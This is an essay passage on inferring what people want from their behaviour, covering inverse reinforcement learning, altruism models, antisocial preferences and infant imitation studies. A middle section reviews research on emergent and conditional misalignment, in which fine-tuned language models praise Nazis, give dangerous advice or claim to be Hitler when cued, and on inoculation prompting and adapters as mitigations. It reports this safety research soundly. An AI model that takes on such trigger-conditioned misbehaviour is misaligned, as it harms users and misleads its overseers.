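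Removing the request tests whether people share because of pressure. In the cooking game, the program could have made no requests to half of the participants, and how much less they shared than the other half would have measured the effect of the requests. Outside a laboratory, a designer can look for gifts that nobody asked for.

The choices in Stanley and colleagues' experiments remove several of these motives at once. One player chooses between two options, each of which fixes a payment for both players, and the other has no say. The researchers drew each payment at random from 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible games. In many of them, helping the other player doesn't narrow the gap. If a person chooses between 5 each and an option that gives them 4 and the other player 5, someone who only dislikes being ahead has no reason to choose the second option. Neither does someone who cares about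 the other player, since it helps nobody. If the first option instead gave the other player 2, the caring person would have a reason to accept the loss.

But so does the person who dislikes being ahead, because the first option would leave them three ahead. The two motives lead to different choices when one option is an equal split. If the options are 3 coins each, or 2 for the chooser and 5 for the other player, the second is worth 2 more to a person with w = 1.5. Someone who only dislikes being ahead would choose the first, because they are ahead in neither option and the second gives them one coin less.

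Stanley and colleagues used choices like these to compare 526 formulas for what people value. The best one had seven parameters, including separate terms for the other player's payment, for being ahead and for being behind. People disliked being ahead more than being behind, although those who predicted the choices initially expected the opposite. *The cognitive basis of social behavior* uses a smaller version of this design. In anonymous choices, participants could pay €2 to give someone else €6, once when they were better off than the other person and once when they were worse off. A person who pays even when worse off can't be doing it to narrow the gap, and by the bound, their w is at least a third.

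### Several people at once

Designers often have recordings of people working together and can't arrange anonymous gifts or new prices. Villin and Dimitrakakis, in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, show that changing who works with whom can serve instead. In their model, each person has private wants, r, and an altruism level, λ:

reward for person i = rᵢ + [λᵢ ÷ (n − 1)] × the sum of everyone else's r

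where n is the number of people in the group. With two people, λ is the same as w. A λ of 0 describes a selfish person, and a negative λ describes someone who gains when others lose.

When the learner sees only one group, it can't reliably tell private wants from altruism. Suppose Ann keeps passing onions to Ben. She may care about Ben's soup, or she may just like passing onions. If she still passes them when grouped with Cara, who has no use for onions, she probably likes passing them. If she stops, she probably cared about Ben's soup. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if the learner sees each person in two groups that affect events differently enough, it can recover every λ exactly, and everyone's private wants up to a constant. The proof assumes the learner knows their choice probabilities precisely.

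They tested this on simulated people in randomly generated games, with errors scaled so that random guessing scores 1. Their best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 with data from several groups and 0.352 with data from one. The extra groups helped less with another of their methods, which assumes that everyone makes Boltzmann choices in response to everyone else. Its error was 0.040 with several groups and 0.059 with one. The simulated people did choose that way, but real people might not.

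In a second test, three simulated cooks, all selfish or slightly hostile to each other, worked in pairs. The learner inferred what each cook wanted, and the researchers then replaced one cook with a program they could set to any level of altruism. With recordings of all three pairs, the program helped its partner almost as well as one given the partner's true goals. With a rival method that used recordings of only one pair, raising the program's altruism didn't help the partner and sometimes made things worse, because the program was pursuing something the partner didn't want.

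All of these people were simulated, and the model assumes that they know each other's wants and are equally altruistic towards everyone. Villin and Dimitrakakis accept the second assumption to keep the model simple, but most people would give up far more for their own child than for a stranger. If a parent works one shift with their child and another with a stranger, the learner might attribute the difference in the parent's behaviour to a change in what the parent likes doing.

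## Selfish and harmful demonstrations

In a recording of the robbery, the robber uses a knife to get ten coins, and the victim gives them up to avoid being hurt. The robber isn't confused, under threat or acting from habit, so his behaviour is good evidence of what he wants. The designer has to decide what a machine should do with that knowledge.

### Learning what a bad person wants

Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL with Andrew Ng, argues in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine can study bad behaviour without picking it up, just as criminologists study crime without becoming criminals. His example is an official who demands bribes for building permits because his salary won't pay for his children's education. A program that copies the official will take bribes, but one that infers his reward function learns that he wants his children to go to university and can look for a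 way to pay for this that harms nobody.

This works because the inferred reward function assigns value to outcomes, so the machine can reach the same outcome by a different act. The reward function also describes the official's preferences, not the machine's, just as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot learns that people want coffee without coming to want coffee for itself.

But keeping the machine's aims separate from the robber's doesn't protect his victims if the machine aims to give him what he wants. If the robot in cooperative IRL serves someone who is indifferent to strangers, a stranger's ten coins are worth 10 to that person, and the robot has a reason to take them. Russell accepts that a machine loyal only to its owner would serve the owner at other people's expense. He also sees a problem with a machine that weighs everyone equally, since it might leave its tired owner without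 dinner to help people in greater need elsewhere.

The designer has to decide how much each person's wants count, because behaviour doesn't determine this. In the Boltzmann model, choices depend only on beta multiplied by the reward, so two people's rewards have no common unit until somebody assigns one. The coin example sets the value of a person's own coin at 1 for everybody, which already counts a rich person's coin the same as a poor person's.

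### Selfishness and malice

It also matters why the robber harms people. Suppose the learner considers three kinds of person: caring (w = 1.5), indifferent (w = 0) and malicious (w = −1). The malicious person values a stranger losing a coin as much as gaining one. The learner gives each kind a probability of one third, and beta is 0.2. Taking ten coins from a stranger is worth 10 − 10w, and spending five coins to destroy ten of the stranger's is worth −5 − 10w.

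| | Caring | Indifferent | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for taking ten coins | −5 | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of taking them | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Belief after seeing it | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Reward for paying five to destroy ten | −20 | −5 | 5 |
| Chance of doing so | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Belief after seeing it | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.72 |

A theft is poor evidence of malice because the profit explains it. Harm is much better evidence when the person gives something up to cause it, just as a sacrifice made to help someone is good evidence of caring. A machine can satisfy a robber who is indifferent to his victim by helping him earn the same amount honestly, but it can't fully satisfy a malicious robber without hurting somebody.

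### Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences

The economist John Harsanyi dealt with malice in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). In his form of utilitarianism, the best arrangement is the one that satisfies people's preferences most on average. He counts only "true" preferences, which are what someone would want if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. This excludes preferences based on mistakes, but a sadist can be well informed and reason carefully, so Harsanyi also excludes antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

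Harsanyi argues that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person can't create a duty to help them hurt someone else out of malice. A malicious person's other wants, such as food, rest or company, still count in full.

Suppose a machine serves both the stranger and an owner with w = −1.5, and adds up their rewards. Destroying the stranger's ten coins is worth 15 to the owner and −10 to the stranger, for a total of 5, so the machine should do it. If it leaves out the owner's malice, the total is −10 and it should leave the coins alone. Giving malice less weight wouldn't be enough, because small amounts add up across people. If a hundred spectators each have w = −0.2, each gains 2 from the stranger's loss, and their combined gain of 200 outweighs it.

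One objection is that this exclusion has no basis in utilitarianism. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that a sadist's pleasure isn't bad in itself. In his view, we find it repugnant because sadists in our world do harm, and the utilitarian sum already includes that harm. The hundred spectators are a problem for Smart's position, but his point also applies to machines, since a designer who excludes some wants is no longer just learning what people value. I think some moral choice is unavoidable, because including malice in the sum is also a moral choice.

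A more practical objection is that behaviour doesn't show which preferences are antisocial. Suppose you refuse the two coins out of ten in the earlier bargaining example. Accepting is worth 2 + 8w, so a learner whose only social variable is w will infer that your w is below −0.25. It will classify you as malicious, even though you were objecting to an unfair split. If it then discards your preference as antisocial, it will ignore your objection to the unfairness.

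Envy is harder still. Russell writes Alice's total reward in terms of her own well-being, a, and Bob's, b:

reward = a + C × b − E × (b − a) + P × (a − b) = (1 + E + P) × a + (C − E − P) × b

C is how much Alice cares about Bob, E is how much she envies him, and P is how much pride she takes in doing better than him. Her choices depend only on the ratio between the two bracketed weights. With C = 0.5, E = 0.3 and P = 0.2, the weights are 1.5 and 0, so she acts exactly like someone with no feelings about Bob. Without envy and pride, her w would be 0.5. Under Harsanyi's rule, the designer should use 0.5, but can't learn that number from her behaviour. Russell is more willing to let designers discount sadism, cautiously, than envy and pride, which affect much of what people ordinarily want.

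The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting *external preferences*, which are preferences about what other people get. He argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that counting them gives some people more than their fair share of weight. If a popular person gains ten coins, the total includes both their gain and the pleasure of everyone who likes them. On this view, it is inconsistent to exclude malicious preferences but count affectionate ones. But a machine that excluded both would ignore everything a parent wants for their child, unless the child wants it too.

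Harsanyi's test does not rule out ordinary selfishness, such as the indifferent robber's wish for ten coins. The robber gains what the victim loses, so the theft itself adds up to zero, and the total might even be positive if he is much poorer than the victim. Harsanyi responds by judging rules instead of single acts. A rule that allowed such thefts would leave people frightened and less willing to work or save, so its total effect would be bad. A machine that infers rewards from individual recordings has no information about those wider effects unless the designer supplies it.

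### When a program copies the act

Imitation learning does not separately represent what the person wanted, so a program that clones the robber threatens strangers and takes their coins. Language models have made this a practical concern. Developers often *fine-tune* a model, which means they continue its training on chosen examples, each pairing a prompt with a reply. This is behaviour cloning, with the prompt as the situation and the reply as the action.

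Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with code containing security flaws that users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. Outside coding, the models also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. They called this broad misbehaviour after narrow training *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after this training, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

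Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison datasets. One had secure code in reply to the same requests. The other had the same insecure code, but the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. Neither dataset produced broad misbehaviour in their tests. The teaching dataset is the more important comparison because it differs from the harmful one only in the stated reason for writing the code.

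A small calculation shows why the reason for a harmful demonstration might matter. Suppose a learner starts with a probability of 0.01 that a programmer is malicious rather than helpful. Helpful programmers leave a security flaw in one program out of ten, and malicious ones in nine out of ten. After three flawed programs, the probability that the programmer is malicious rises to 0.88. But if the customer asked for the flaws, both kinds of programmer will include them nine times out of ten, and the probability stays at 0.01. Like the bystander's promise of twenty coins, the request gives everyone the same reason to act. Fine-tuning doesn't calculate these probabilities, but it may have a similar effect.

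### Stating that the bad behaviour is wanted

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method in *Inoculation Prompting*. During training, they add an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour, and they leave it out when people use the model. In a simple test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When the examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

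The method also works when the two habits appear in different examples. After training on equal numbers of Spanish and French answers, a model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues then tried a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another contained answers that cheat on tests, and the third contained harmless but unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced broad misbehaviour in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A model trained on insecure code, for example, continued to write it.

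The method seems to depend on what the model already associates with the words in the instruction. An instruction that described the flawed code worked, but a similar one that mentioned code without mentioning flaws did not. In another test, the researchers first taught a smaller model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an instruction to speak Spanish. A similar test with "Alice", who used capitals, had a weaker effect.

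In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, checked whether models still learn the useful part of the data. They used four kinds of flawed example:

- code that passes one visible test and fails on other inputs
- restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a high score
- maths answers that always told the user they were right
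- toxic but persuasive replies that people had posted on Reddit

The method reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four tests and mostly preserved the wanted behaviour. In the coding test, every training example was a cheat. Two of the four instructions still produced a model that wrote more correct solutions than before training, probably because it learned the form of the task from the cheats.

Wichers and colleagues also looked for a way to choose the instruction in advance. Instructions that made the untrained model misbehave more tended to protect it better during training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the untrained model ignored the instructions, so this method did not help. Small changes in wording also had large effects. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked in the maths test, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it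 much less effective.

### Misbehaviour that returns

These results come from tests without the added instruction. When Dubiński and colleagues tested models on prompts that resembled their training data, much of the misbehaviour came back. They call this *conditional misalignment*. The next table gives the share of misaligned answers on the standard test of eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and the share when the researchers added a cue from the training data.

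| Training data | Model | Standard test | Test with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1% (teaching cue) |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.3% (teaching cue) |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% (answer as a piece of code) |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% (answer as a piece of code) |
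| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41% (answer as a piece of code) |
| 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0 | 1.4% to 8.7% (three sea-themed questions) |

The first row affects how we read the original teaching comparison, in which asking for insecure code for a class prevented misbehaviour on ordinary questions. But when Dubiński and colleagues put the same questions in a classroom frame, GPT-4.1 sometimes gave answers such as that women belong in the kitchen, even though the frame said that the answer contained no intentional errors. Models trained on secure code almost never gave such answers with the same frame. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o.

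Inoculation had a similar weakness. Models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction misbehaved again under harmless instructions, such as to be as truth-seeking as possible. Tan and colleagues had also found that their models misbehaved when an instruction mentioned writing code.

A more extreme test used 90 questions and answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 answers shared an unusual format. After ordinary training, models given that format said they were Hitler in 31% of answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of them claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers. But they did so almost every time when given the instruction, and often when given the opposite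 one ("Never adopt any unexpected characters"). A different inoculation prompt led to fewer unexpected results, so the result depends on the wording.

The effect is weaker when a model trains on its own output. In one test, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each wrote wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so. GPT-4.1 then misbehaved under the original instruction 11.6% of the time when it trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% when it trained on Qwen3-32B's. In a third model, DeepSeek-V3.1, misbehaviour under the original instruction fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training examples included reasoning that explained why the answer was wrong on purpose.

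These differences may explain why inoculation has worked well in industry. Dubiński and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own training, and that the company has begun using it for its Claude models. That training used the model's own attempts and included reasoning. The model learned to cheat on tests, which is probably less closely tied to malice than writing insecure code is. Anthropic's evaluations also left out the inoculation prompt, so that figure doesn't measure what happens when a similar prompt appears in use.

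### Why the context matters

Tan and colleagues explain inoculation by arguing that training changes a model most when the examples are surprising, meaning unlikely under its current behaviour. Insecure code is surprising from a helpful assistant, and training can make it less so by making the model more malicious in general. If an instruction already calls for malice, the code is less surprising, so training changes the model less. They describe this as "explaining away" the bad intent in the data.

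Dubiński and colleagues add that training can reduce surprise by changing the model's behaviour everywhere, or only in contexts that share some feature with the examples. Inoculation and adding ordinary chats both reduce the general change, but they don't necessarily remove the context-specific one. If all the insecure code is presented as classroom material, the model can learn to misbehave in response to that framing.

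Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that a general change of character occurs. They argue that bad behaviour spreads to prompts that are similar to the training data, and that we can predict where it will spread before training begins. They took 822 prompts from public chatbot conversations, all of which could have a harmful answer. Before fine-tuning the model, they measured how far its internal activity on each prompt was from its average activity on the harmful training prompts. After fine-tuning, they had another model score the harm in its answers from 0 to 100.

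Prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful answers. The average rank correlation with distance was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before the harmful training. The same content caused about half as much misbehaviour when it appeared as code instead of advice. In models instructed to be evil, the average correlation with distance was −0.08, and it ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across four models. This difference suggests that the harmful training did not simply make the models evil.

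The correlation looks tighter than it would for single prompts because Li and colleagues averaged scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported each model's best-performing layer. Their automatic judge's scores also had a correlation of only 0.60 with human ratings. Many other layers showed the same pattern, though, and the account fits the fish recipes well. It explains less about the teaching dataset, which they didn't test. Distance can help predict which prompts will bring out bad behaviour, but the stated purpose may still affect how much of it the model learns.

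### Adapters and selective inoculation

Two later methods try to stop the added instruction from becoming a trigger. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and remove later. They first train one adapter to produce the unwanted behaviour. They then attach it, keep it fixed, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted behaviour, this training pushes the second less strongly to learn it. Finally, they remove the first adapter.

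An adapter can also supply behaviour that no instruction can produce. In one test, the training data were French sentences in a letter-shifting code that the model didn't know. Adapters allowed the model to learn French without reliably learning the code, which an inoculation prompt failed to do. They also worked for hate speech that a safety-trained model refused to write on request. A random adapter didn't help, so the benefit depends on what the adapter has learned.

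In three tests where inoculation prompts had left surprising triggers, the basic adapter left none that the researchers could find. An automated search for prompts that bring out harmful behaviour also found none that made the model worse than before training. But the basic adapter suppressed more of the wanted behaviour. Two variants preserved more of it but left more triggers. Across nine tests, the adapters offered the best trade-offs on average, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

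*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) keeps the instruction but doesn't apply it to every example. The method needs a small set of examples that show the good behaviour without the bad. These get a variety of ordinary prompts, and all the others get the inoculation prompt. In the main version, the clean set was 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated it until it made up 25% of the training. This gave the model repeated training on continuing the good behaviour when nobody asks for the bad one.

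In six tests, this reduced unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts more than standard inoculation did, and preserved more of the wanted behaviour on average. It also produced less emergent misalignment in all three tests with harmful advice. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so part of the benefit came from the variety of ordinary prompts. The model would still misbehave when explicitly asked to.

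### Filtering, relabelling and reframing

A designer with harmful examples can remove them, change what they teach the program to do, or change the stated reason for them.

| Method | What happens to a harmful example | What the designer needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removed | A way to recognise it | Useful behaviour disappears with it |
| Relabelling | Kept, with a bad mark, a lower weight or a corrected reply | A judgement on each example | Wrong or biased judgements |
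| Reframing | Kept, with a prompt that asks for it | A description of the bad behaviour | The prompt, or something like it, becomes a trigger |

Filtering is the obvious choice when harmful examples are few and easy to recognise. It works poorly when good and bad appear in the same example, as in a well-documented program with a security flaw. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that training on the clean 5% alone preserved much less of the wanted behaviour than their method did. Training longer on those few examples preserved more of it but badly damaged the quality of some models' answers. Filtering also has to be thorough, because in Dubiński and colleagues' tests, insecure code that made up only 5% of the data still caused misbehaviour when the researchers asked for answers as code.

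Relabelling includes the confidence scores and labelled failures that help with accidental demonstrations. Designers can also have another model rewrite the harmful part of a reply, or tag harmful text so that the model learns to produce it only after the tag. Wichers and colleagues point out that tagging requires labels for individual examples, whereas inoculation needs only one description of the behaviour. If the tag works, it has the same weakness as an inoculation prompt, because the model can still produce the harmful text when the tag is present.

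Reframing takes little effort, and when Wichers and colleagues tested it on clean data, they found no significant loss of task performance. But the designer has to know about the bad behaviour beforehand. In two of the six models they tested, reframing also made the model more willing to misbehave on request. Longer training seemed to weaken the protection.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately put some examples in the wrong group. Harmful examples among the clean ones caused much more unwanted behaviour, while clean examples under the inoculation prompt caused hardly any. These results suggest that a designer who combines filtering with reframing should reframe any uncertain example and keep the ordinary prompts for examples that are almost certainly clean.

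### What a model learns from stated intent

In the insecure-code experiments, training on the same replies had different effects depending on the reason given for them. This is the best evidence so far that recording why someone did something changes what an imitation learner takes from it. The meaning of the reason matters during training, since irrelevant instructions don't protect the model. But the model also partly learns to link the behaviour to the instruction's wording. If it misbehaves under an instruction with the opposite meaning, it hasn't learned that the behaviour was acceptable only for a particular purpose.

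The stated reasons were also invented. No teacher had asked for the code in the teaching dataset, and no malicious assistant wrote the answers about recorder solos. The method works whether or not the reason is true. This is convenient for a designer but worrying for anyone who wants a machine to learn from honest accounts of behaviour. If a robber's recordings are all labelled as collecting for charity, a program that copies them may well learn to associate robbery with collecting for charity.

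Models also wrote much of the training text. GPT-4.1 wrote the fish recipes, and GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B wrote the wrong trivia answers. Text like this usually has one fault and one clear purpose, while a person who writes careless code may be tired, rushed, badly taught and slightly resentful at once. People did write the Reddit replies, and four of the five inoculation prompts reduced harassment there. However, the researchers had kept only replies that were both toxic and persuasive, and they didn't know why anyone had written them.

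These experiments all measured how a model behaved after training, not whether it had inferred what a person wanted. The cooking-game study, by contrast, trained a separate reward function on people's choices. A more direct test would use real acts by people who had explained their reasons at the time. Researchers could train one model with the true reasons, one with the reasons shuffled between acts and one with none, then compare how they behave in new situations. If the model trained on true reasons did no better than the one trained on shuffled reasons, it would be learning from the presence of an excuse, regardless of its content.

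## Testing whether a learner separates meant from unmeant acts

A designer can test whether a learner takes intention into account by showing it the same movement twice, once meant or freely chosen and once accidental or forced. In this *matched-pair test*, any difference in the learner's conclusions must come from the circumstances. In the ten-coin example, one recording shows a free gift and the other shows the same hand passing the coins to a robber. The learner's belief that the person is caring should rise from 0.50 to 0.86 after the gift, but stay at 0.50 after a robbery in which refusing would cost 100 coins.

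A learner that reaches 0.86 both times fails because it has ignored the knife. One that stays at 0.50 both times also fails, because it has learned nothing from sincere gifts.

The best-developed tests of this kind come from research on infants, who can't explain how they interpret an adult's behaviour. Psychologists instead watch what the infants copy.

### Accidents and failed attempts

Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998), in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, had 20 infants watch an adult perform two-step actions that made something interesting happen. The adult said "There!" after some actions to mark them as intentional and "Woops!" after others to mark them as accidental. When the infants had a turn, they copied almost twice as many of the intentional actions as the accidental ones.

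*The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, a set of tests for children under four, includes a version of this task. The experimenter flaps the lid of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!", and the box opens to show a fish. The child scores a point only for pressing the button and leaving the lid alone, so a child who copies both actions gets no credit.

A child could still pass by responding to the tone of voice, since the cheerful word always goes with the intentional act. The accidents were also staged, so these tasks measure how children respond to acted signs of an accident, which may look different from real ones.

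Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested children without using the exclamations. Eighteen-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something, then did what the adult had been trying to do, although they had never seen it done. In a second experiment, a mechanical device traced the same movements, and the children did not complete the act.

Other experiments keep the outcome the same and change the intention. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2015), in *The Development of Infants’ Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions*, showed infants a cartoon circle trying to climb a hill. One character tried to push it up, but both slid to the bottom. Another pushed it down. The infants then saw the circle approach one of the characters. Sixteen-month-olds looked longer when it approached the one that had pushed it down, which suggests they expected it to prefer the failed helper.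 Twelve-month-olds showed this pattern when the help succeeded but not when it failed. In a further experiment that left the outcomes unclear, the twelve-month-olds did take intention into account.

Intention can also affect whether a learner trusts a signal. *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’* describes an experiment in which a person put a marker on one box deliberately and dropped it on another by accident. Children, chimpanzees and orangutans all looked for food in the deliberately marked box more often. A similar study of chimpanzees, however, found no such preference.

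### The adult who lit a lamp with her head

The best-known matched pair compares a free act with a constrained one. In 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. *Beyond rational imitation*, by Király, Csibra and Gergely, recounts that 69% of the infants who saw her hands free later touched the lamp with their own heads, compared with 21% of the others. The original paper called this *rational imitation*.

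The calculation resembles the one for the robbery. Suppose an infant starts with a probability of 0.2 that using the head instead of the hands has some hidden advantage. An adult with free hands would use her head 90% of the time if it did and 5% of the time if it didn't, so seeing her do it raises the probability to 0.82. An adult whose hands are full would use her head in either case, so the probability stays at 0.2 and the infant has no reason to copy her.

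Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, proposed a simpler explanation. The odd sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket may distract infants from what she does with her head. The researchers repeated the original experiment with similar results, then added two versions. In one, the adult wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up so the infants could get used to it. In the other, her hands were free, but she put two red smiley faces on the table.

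Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) tested 63 children in a laboratory, at home and in day care for *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*. They found that the children copied the head touch equally often whether or not they could see the adult's hands.

| Experiment | Copied when hands were free or visible | Copied when hands were occupied or covered |
|---|---|---|
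| Gergely, Bekkering and Király | 69% | 21% |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 71% (10 of 14) | 29% (4 of 14) |
| Beisert and colleagues, new conditions | 53% (8 of 15, with smiley faces) | 73% (11 of 15, familiar blanket) |
| Heimann and colleagues | 46% (12 of 26) | 46% (17 of 37) |

Beisert and colleagues describe their results as the opposite of what rational imitation predicts. The familiar-blanket condition is good evidence for this, because the infants had seen for several minutes that the adult couldn't use her hands, and most of them copied her anyway. The smiley-face condition is weaker evidence, because its 53% rate falls between those of the two original groups and doesn't differ significantly from either.

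Heimann and colleagues' result has another possible explanation. Their experimenter never shivered or said she was cold, so the children may not have understood why her hands were covered. The researchers mention an earlier study in which 12-month-olds made the distinction only when the adult's hands were tied to the table.

A third explanation is that infants lean on their hands when they bend down to the lamp, so they may find it easier to copy an adult who does the same. Researchers who favour this view fastened the blanket with a large button, which left the adult's hands free underneath it, and infants copied her less. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that the infants couldn't see her hands and may not have known what the button was for. Posture also doesn't easily explain the results with the familiar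 blanket, since that adult wasn't leaning on her hands either. All these studies show that it is hard to change how free a person is to act without also changing how the scene looks.

### The defenders' reply

Király and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They admit that the original explanation was almost impossible to refute, because it attributed both copying when the adult's hands were free and not copying when they weren't to rational inference.

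Their new explanation is that infants treat the act as a lesson if the adult looks at and talks to them. An adult who could easily use her hands but makes a point of using her head seems to be showing that people ought to light this lamp that way. If her hands are busy holding a blanket, that explains why she used her head, and the infant learns only that touching the lamp turns it on. In their experiment, 14-month-olds were pedagogic learners in the sense used earlier, because they copied the odd act only when the adult demonstrated it to them, not when they merely saw her do it.

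Attention could still explain part of this result. *The development of social learning* reports that calling a child's name and making eye contact increase imitation at several ages, but also that children use these signals to know when to pay attention. Infants also don't always copy odd acts by unconstrained adults. In *Human Toddlers’ Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors Provide No Evidence*, infants of the same age watched an adult hit a cup with her elbow while her hands were free, but then used their own hands to hit it.

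Older children often copy steps that have no effect. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times after a demonstration. Király and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which preschool children copied actions they had already found to be unnecessary, because they took the actions to be rules. Such copying can be sensible, since eating with cutlery is harder than eating with your hands, and a child who ignored every inefficient step would never learn to use cutlery.

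The demonstrator may therefore have meant to do a pointless step, and copying it may be correct. A designer testing a machine should base the right answers on how the scenes were made, because children's responses are too varied and disputed to serve as the standard.

### Choices with and without alternatives

Children also seem to consider what else a person could have chosen. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) explain this with the same Boltzmann choice rule and Bayesian updating that IRL uses. They model an option's value as the sum of how much the person likes each of its features.

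In the modelled experiment, a squirrel puppet took five red discs from a box of toys. Three- and four-year-olds then chose which of three toys the squirrel liked, and did so twice with different toys. Guessing would give an average of 0.67 correct choices out of two. The last column of the table shows a simplified calculation, which assumes that the squirrel is equally likely to have no preference or to give red discs an extra value of 2.

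| Red discs in the box | Children's choices of the disc, out of 2 | Chance of five discs with no preference | Belief that the squirrel likes discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1.29 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 18% | 1.67 | 0.0002 | 0.998 |

If the box contains only discs, the squirrel has to take discs, so its choices give no evidence of what it prefers. Children still chose the disc slightly more often than chance, but not significantly so. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the children thought the squirrel could have taken nothing. Adding this option improved the model's fit, but they added it after seeing the mismatch, so it needs a separate test. They predict that children will stop favouring the disc if they know that the squirrel has to take something.

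Lucas and colleagues also report an experiment that more closely matches the free and forced versions of the coin example. Sixteen-month-olds watched someone choose a boring toy six times. The infants later offered that person a boring toy 44% of the time if the person had passed over plenty of exciting toys, but only 9% of the time if there had been nothing else to choose.

Children also judge how strong a preference is. In another experiment, a puppet chose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. Although the puppet had chosen B more often, 86% of four-year-olds thought it preferred A, as the model predicts.

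The model may also explain why younger infants often give an adult food she dislikes. In one experiment, an adult showed pleasure at eating broccoli and disgust at eating crackers, then asked for some food. Only 12.5% of the 14-month-olds gave her broccoli, compared with 69% of the 18-month-olds. Lucas and colleagues compare a learner that assumes everyone has the same tastes with one that allows for differences. Assuming shared tastes is simpler and explains a small amount of data well, especially if the learner's family mostly agree. As disagreements accumulate, it becomes more probable that tastes differ. This account fits the results for both age groups, but the researchers chose the family's simulated tastes.

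A constraint can make an act more informative about its goal. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, showed infants a red block that repeatedly took a curved path to an object. When a wall stood in the way, the detour looked efficient, so the infants seemed to conclude that the block wanted to reach the object. They looked longer when it later went to a new object (10.8 seconds) than when it went to the old one in a new place (7.4 seconds). Without the wall, the same curved path produced no such difference (5.1 and 6.0 seconds).

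### Recognising an accident and learning from it

Researchers can ask a machine directly whether an act was intentional, which they cannot do with infants. *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (2020) introduced a collection of online videos of people's mishaps. A program has to tell intentional from unintentional action in these videos and find the moment when things go wrong.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) gave language models stories in which someone says something hurtful without knowing the relevant facts. GPT-4 struggled with these stories, while LLaMA2 did better than people. A follow-up varied how likely it was that the speaker knew the facts, and found that LLaMA2's advantage was illusory, possibly because it tended to say that people didn't know. Newer models have replaced both, so the scores are out of date, but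 the follow-up shows why a test of accidents needs matching stories about deliberate acts.

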